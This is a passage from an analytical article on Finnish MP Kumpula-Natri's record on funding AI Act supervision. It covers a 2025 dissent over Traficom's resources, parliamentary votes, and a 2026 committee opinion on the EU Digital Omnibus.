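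Kumpula-Natri was the first of five members to sign a dissent, dated 21 November 2025. The others were Harakka and Lotta Hamari from her own party, Tynkkynen from the Greens and Johannes Yrttiaho from the Left Alliance. They called the plan short-sighted and irresponsible. They wrote that Traficom had warned of significant risks and immediately needed 14 person-years of extra staff time, plus €150,000 to €200,000 for each AI model it inspected. Ten inspections would cost up to €2 million, compared with an estimate of €5 million for all the authorities together. The dissenters feared that small companies might get no advice at all, which would slow innovation and the creation of new firms.

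This adds numbers to her May argument and is the best evidence of what she wanted. Still, the dissent proposed only new wording for two paragraphs of the committee's reasoning. That wording would have recorded Parliament's concern without giving Traficom any money. She had acknowledged in May that the budget was a separate matter.

She did not speak when the bill came back to the chamber. Both speakers at the first reading on 2 December supported it, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 119/2025 rd* (2025). At the second reading on 10 December, the Green member Hanna Holopainen proposed the dissent's wording and the Social Democrat Lauri Lyly seconded it. Holopainen said that Traficom was also facing a cut of about €14 million a year, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 125/2025 rd* (2025). That is almost three times the estimated annual cost of all Finland's AI supervision,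 so "moving existing money around" meant taking it from an agency already facing cuts. Holopainen also cited the transport and communications committee, which had reported a risk that without more resources the Act would not meet its aims of supporting innovation and making the law predictable.

Two days later the chamber rejected the dissent's wording by 113 votes to 48, with 38 members absent (Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 128/2025 vp* (2025)).

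The sandboxes were also late. The government had planned for that law to start on 1 February 2026, but in early 2026 officials were still discussing the data protection ombudsman's role in the sandboxes. Kumpula-Natri had asked in September 2024 who would run them. The delay supports her complaint that slow administration was keeping a useful part of the Act from companies, though it does not show that lack of money was the cause.

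### What slows companies down

The AI Act's heaviest duties did not yet apply in 2026, so it was too early to measure their effect. Companies could still hold back in anticipation of them, and members of the Finnish Parliament heard that unclear rules were making companies do so.

In Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TaVL 6/2026 vp* (2026), an opinion of 17 March 2026 on the Digital Omnibus package, the Economic Affairs Committee wrote that EU rules on AI, data, privacy and cybersecurity could each be justified but had a heavy combined effect. It said that overlaps and uncertainty about interpretation had partly slowed the adoption of new digital solutions, and that Europe had fallen behind its main competitors in using data and AI. Kumpula-Natri took part in approving the opinion and did not dissent.

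The committee's opinion is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that regulation itself does not limit growth. It fits better with the rest of what she said, because the committee blamed overlap and uncertainty more than the aims of the rules. A committee opinion is also a collective text, and members accept sentences they would not have written themselves.

The opinion has limits as evidence. The committee heard from two ministries, Traficom and three business associations. It also received written comments from the data protection ombudsman's office and from Kumpula-Natri's future employer, Teknologiateollisuus, which sent its *Lausunto* (2026) on 24 February. These organisations know the rules well, but the business groups have an interest in lighter ones. The opinion's only figure on company growth comes from the EU competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime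 minister. Experts cited it as showing that growth in data-driven companies had slowed by as much as 15–20%, partly because of strict data protection law. This supports Rydman's general worry, but it concerns a different law. Even for data protection, how authorities apply the rules may matter as much as their content. In the September 2024 debate, Pauli Kiuru of the National Coalition had complained that Finland interpreted the EU's data protection regulation too cautiously.

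A third explanation is that the technical standards were missing. In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026), the Irish liberal who co-led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, described a practical crisis over those standards as the reason for the proposal. Kumpula-Natri was right about the kind of problem, since companies were waiting for usable instructions. But standards come from European bodies, so generous Finnish funding for Traficom would not have produced them any sooner. In her May speech she mentioned that more detailed guidance from the Commission was still to come, but she blamed any lost growth on national funding.

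A comparison between member states would test her claim better than any of this. The Act is the same everywhere in the EU, so if she is right, companies should adopt high-risk systems faster where authorities have the staff to advise them. If adoption is equally slow whether or not the authorities are well funded, Rydman's explanation becomes more likely. A proper test has to wait because the high-risk duties have been postponed, which also gives the Finnish authorities more time to find staff.

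### Her position on the Digital Omnibus

Kumpula-Natri has made no known personal statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, so the committee's March 2026 opinion is the closest available indication of her view. The committee supported postponing the high-risk duties, provided companies got a fixed date by which standards and guidance would be ready. It doubted the Commission's estimate that the AI changes would save €300–430 million a year, and wanted further simplification without weakening the aims of the rules.

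Yrttiaho, who had signed the November dissent with her, was the only member to object this time. He argued that the package served the priorities of big technology companies, that the duties should not be postponed as the Commission proposed, and that people urgently needed to know which content was artificial. He also called it misleading to say that deregulation would make the EU more competitive, because he said it would strengthen the dominance of American platforms. Kumpula-Natri, Hamari and Tynkkynen had sided with him on funding but did not join this objection. They may have thought a delay was reasonable while the standards were missing, or they may not have considered the opinion worth a dissent.

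One proposed change concerned AI literacy, the subject of one of her 2022 amendments. The Commission wanted to move the duty from companies to governments and itself. Several experts backed this because companies could not tell how much training was enough. The committee wrote that private and public organisations should keep promoting AI literacy systematically, but it did not defend the legal duty on companies.
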